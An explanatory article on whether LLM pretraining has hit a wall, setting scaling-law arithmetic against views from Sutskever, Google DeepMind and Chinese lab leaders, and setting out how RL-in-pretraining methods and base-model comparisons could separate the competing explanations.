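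In January, Jingcheng Hu and colleagues (2026), again including Zhang, had introduced *PaCoRe* (parallel coordinated reasoning), which lets a model use far more written reasoning than fits in its context. The model writes many solutions in parallel and condenses each into a short message. It then reads the messages together and starts another round, and the last round gives the answer. The researchers used outcome rewards to train the model to combine the messages, which may disagree or all be wrong. With about two million tokens per problem, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 94.5 per cent on problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, against 93.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5. The gap is smaller than one problem on a 30-problem test, so the two are effectively level.

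StepFun used the same method in Step3-VL-10B, a model for images and text that it released openly that month. It pretrained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens, then ran more than a thousand rounds of reinforcement learning. The model has about a hundredth of Step-2's parameters and scored 94.4 per cent on AIME 2025 with parallel reasoning.

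## How the claim bears on the pretraining wall dispute

People who say that pretraining has hit a wall may mean that good text is running out, that each further reduction in loss costs too much, that lower loss no longer makes models more useful, or that the objective rewards the wrong behaviour on some tasks, however much text and money a developer has. Zhang attributes the Step-2 results to the objective, so evidence that text is scarce or expensive to learn from does not support that explanation.

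### What a scaling law predicts

Scaling laws usually take this form:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because the preceding words often leave several reasonable choices for the next one. A/N^α is the extra loss from a network of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from a limited amount of text. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β by training many models and fitting the curve to their losses. The exponents α and β determine how fast the two extra terms shrink as N and D grow.

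In 2022 DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Ten times as many parameters and tokens lower the loss to about 1.81 and take about a hundred times as much computation. Another hundredfold increase in computation lowers it only to about 1.75, half the previous gain. The argument from cost is based on this shrinking gain. The argument from scarce text is that if D stays at 1.4 trillion, no network, however large, gets below about 1.85.

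To predict how many problems a model will solve from either calculation, researchers need a second curve that relates loss to accuracy, and they have to measure it separately for each test. Accuracy usually rises as loss falls, but under Zhang's explanation even the loss on mathematical text can fall while accuracy stays the same. The four claims therefore lead to different expectations for a larger pretraining run.

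| Supposed problem | Loss | Long mathematics before further training | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little good text | Levels off | Levels off along with other abilities | New data, or more learning from each token |
| Too high a price | Falls, but less for the same money | Improves slowly | Cheaper computation and better algorithms |
| Lower loss no longer useful | Falls | Stands still along with other abilities | A different kind of training |
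| Wrong objective for the task | Falls | Stands still or gets worse while other abilities improve | A changed objective, or text with the steps included |

### Sutskever's case against the old recipe

The dispute became public in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that new models at Google and Anthropic had also fallen short of expectations. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left to start Safe Superintelligence (SSI), told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His remark carried extra weight because he had been one of the most influential advocates of scaling.

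A month later, at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, Sutskever based his argument mainly on the scarcity of text. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said in the transcript from CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. Computing power keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, but there is only one internet, and he compared its text to a fossil fuel. This means that D in the formula, unlike N, cannot keep growing. He still thought existing data could take AI further, according to a news report of the talk reposted by Low (2024).

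Sutskever had broadened his argument by November 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him. In the transcript, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, in which companies liked pretraining as a low-risk investment because more data and computing power reliably gave a better model. He still expected the data to run out, but he also doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform what models can do, which is closer to saying that lower loss no longer brings enough useful ability. He allowed that Google's Gemini team appeared to have found a way to get more out of pretraining.

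Sutskever and Zhang disagree about the remedy. Zhang sees training on correct answers as a way to correct a fault of pretraining. Sutskever's most basic complaint was that models generalise far worse than people, and he suspected reinforcement learning of adding to the problem. He said developers take inspiration from the tests they want to do well on when they choose training tasks. He compared the result to a student who masters competitive programming through 10,000 hours of practice but later has a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100. On his view, training on correct answers may produce high scores in mathematics without the broader ability that people expect to go with them.

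Sutskever doubted the pretraining recipe rather than scale itself. In July 2026 SSI made a deal with the chip company Nvidia that will increase its computing power about tenfold. In *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, Wheatley (2026) quotes him as saying, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up." SSI has not published the research, so the deal is not evidence for or against ordinary pretraining.

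### The case that pretraining still pays

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time but not a reasoning model. It is a useful comparison for Step-2 because OpenAI also advertised its emotional intelligence. In OpenAI's launch figures, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-4o and 87.3 per cent for o3-mini, a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 was therefore better at mathematics than GPT-4o, but the improvement was far smaller than reinforcement learning could produce. The two GPT models probably differed in their data and later training as well as in size.

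Google DeepMind's staff have been the most confident defenders of pretraining. When Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, wrote that the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as big as the team had ever seen, with "no walls in sight". He credited better pretraining and better post-training (all the training after pretraining) but gave no figures for either.

Sebastian Borgeaud, a pretraining lead for Gemini 3, gave a less absolute account in a podcast interview. Brapodd's *DeepMind Gemini 3 Lead* (2025) summarises it as a move from an era of "infinite data" to one of limited data, where choosing data and measuring its effects matter as much as volume. Borgeaud thus accepts part of Sutskever's premise but rejects the conclusion that progress must stop.

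At NeurIPS that December, someone asked members of the Gemini team whether pretraining data was running out. According to notes by an attendee who writes as gdymind, the speaker who replied didn't quite believe it was, since Gemini used only a portion of the available video. Video could supply many tokens, but few of them would be worked mathematics. The speaker also compared pretraining to a zero-sum game between kinds of data. If a developer adds other data faster than mathematics, mathematical skill could stall as models grow, even if next-token prediction is a sound objective. StepFun would have to rule that out before blaming the objective for Step-2's results in mathematics.

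The newest evidence from Google is about the whole training process. In September 2026 the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that Gemini 4 had entered early post-training. 观点新媒体's *谷歌拟年底前推出Gemini 4 已进入后训练早期阶段* (2026) reports that Google preferred to release a version after initial post-training and then keep improving it quickly. Four variants followed between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu attributed much of the improvement to AI systems that help researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs.

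That help can improve every stage of training, and Google has not said how much of Gemini 4's gain came from pretraining. OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally publish scores for their base models either. Strong finished models from these companies are good evidence against a wall for AI progress as a whole, but they provide little evidence about pretraining alone.

The division is easier to see when developers release their base models. DeepSeek's second-generation base model scored 43.4 per cent on MATH, and its successor, V3, scored 61.6 per cent, both with worked examples in the prompt. V3 was larger, learned from 14.8 trillion tokens instead of 8.1 trillion, and had a greater share of mathematics in its corpus, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning directly to the V3 base model, which raised its score on AIME 2024 from 15.6 to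 71.0 per cent. Pretraining was still adding mathematical skill, but reinforcement learning added much more on harder problems.

### Chinese laboratories on price and returns

Leaders of several Chinese laboratories discussed the returns to scale at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026. The moderator, Li Guangmi, said many people thought pretraining had already delivered 70 to 80 per cent of its gains, though the percentage was a figure of speech. The summit's host, Tang Jie, is chief scientist of the AI company Zhipu and a professor at Tsinghua University. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Tang agreed that scaling still raises the upper limit of intelligence but called it "the dumbest way" to do so.

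Tang objected on grounds of cost, questioning whether a developer that increased its data from 10 to 30 terabytes and then to 100 would see enough improvement to justify the expense. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) puts the expense Tang had in mind at one or two billion dollars. With DeepMind's 2022 constants, ten times as much data removes a little under half of the loss due to limited text. Tang proposed judging new methods by "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence per unit of investment. He thought that aggressive reinforcement learning was bringing smaller returns too.

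Two other speakers were more optimistic. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who had worked at OpenAI, saw no sign of a slowdown in models for business use. In ChinaTalk's translation, Yao attributed their progress to steadily larger pretraining and careful post-training on real tasks, and said such models need little radical innovation. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, thought reinforcement learning was still at an early stage because nobody had yet fully scaled up the computing power used for it.

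Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, said the company's optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters, had doubled token efficiency, which would make a limited supply of text go further. If that means reaching the same loss with half the tokens, it has the same effect as doubling D, which cuts the data term by about 18 per cent. Yang also said that transformers outperform LSTMs, an older kind of network, mainly by having a much lower loss on long contexts. Averaging the loss over all positions would partly hide that advantage.

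Zhang's claim doesn't follow from any of these arguments. A laboratory could solve Tang's problem with cheaper computing power, or use Yang's optimiser to help its model learn faster from each page, and still end up with a model that leaves out steps because its training texts leave them out.

### Bringing reasoning into pretraining

Aakanksha Chowdhery, who led pretraining for Google's PaLM model and now works at the AI company Reflection, has a view closer to Zhang's. In TWIML AI's *Rethinking Pre-Training for Agentic AI with Aakanksha Chowdhery*, Chowdhery argues that next-token prediction is limited for multi-step work and that the loss, the attention mechanism and the training data all need to change. Chowdhery wants more "trajectory" data, which records how someone carried out a task from start to finish, but still considers scaling essential. A researcher can therefore criticize the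 training objective and still want larger pretraining runs.

The simplest change is to keep next-token prediction and add text in which the reasoning is complete. Nvidia researchers reported in 2025 that models given such text during pretraining scored 19 per cent higher on average, and that later fine-tuning could not fully make up for its absence. Developers often get this text from models already trained with reinforcement learning. A new base model may be better at mathematics partly because of an older model's reinforcement learning, which makes it even harder to tell what pretraining achieves alone.

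Reinforcement learning can also take place during pretraining itself. In a method that Microsoft researchers proposed in 2025, a model writes a chain of thought before predicting the next token of an ordinary text, and earns a reward if the prediction is right. An Nvidia team's version from the same year, called RLP, rewards the model according to how much the chain of thought helps:

reward = log p(next token | text, chain of thought) − log p(next token | text)

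Suppose an author writes "230" in the earlier tank problem without showing the steps. Without a chain of thought, the model gives that number a probability of 0.2. If it first works out that the pump removes 90 litres and leaves 150, the probability rises to 0.8, and the reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The model is therefore rewarded for reconstructing the steps that the author left out, whereas ordinary pretraining trains it to skip them as the author did. The model can learn this from any text, without a collection of problems and answers.

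Nvidia's team raised the average score of a 12-billion-parameter model on mathematics and science tests from 42.8 to 61.3 per cent this way. But the method takes a lot of computation, because a model that writes a 200-token chain of thought before every token would have to generate 200 trillion tokens to train on a corpus of one trillion. Researchers have therefore used such methods on relatively small amounts of text, often with models that have already had ordinary pretraining.

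### Findings that would separate the claims

The best evidence for Zhang's claim and against a general wall would come from training base models of increasing size on the same mixture of text. Their loss would follow the scaling law, even on mathematical text, and their knowledge and conversation would improve. Their performance on long mathematics problems would stall or get worse, but it would recover when they wrote out every step. If changing the objective then restored steady progress on the same text, a shortage of data could not explain the stall. StepFun has already published the loss curve of its next base model, so testing snapshots along that curve on mathematics would be a natural place to start.

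A general wall would affect other abilities as well as mathematics. If good text had run out, loss would level off as developers enlarged their networks, and new text would improve knowledge, conversation and mathematics together. If the problem were cost, loss would follow the predicted curve, but every ability would improve less for each additional dollar. We would have no reason in either case to expect larger models to skip more steps.

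If larger base models kept improving at long mathematical reasoning, that would count against both Zhang's claim and a general wall. DeepSeek's and GPT-4.5's scores suggest they do, although changes in data and later training complicate both comparisons. The success of reinforcement learning does not settle the dispute because it is compatible with all four claims. Giving base models of different sizes the same reinforcement learning would be more informative. In StepFun's own experiments with Alibaba's models, larger models finished with higher scores, which suggests that larger pretraining runs can be worth paying for even if they improve mathematics only after further training.
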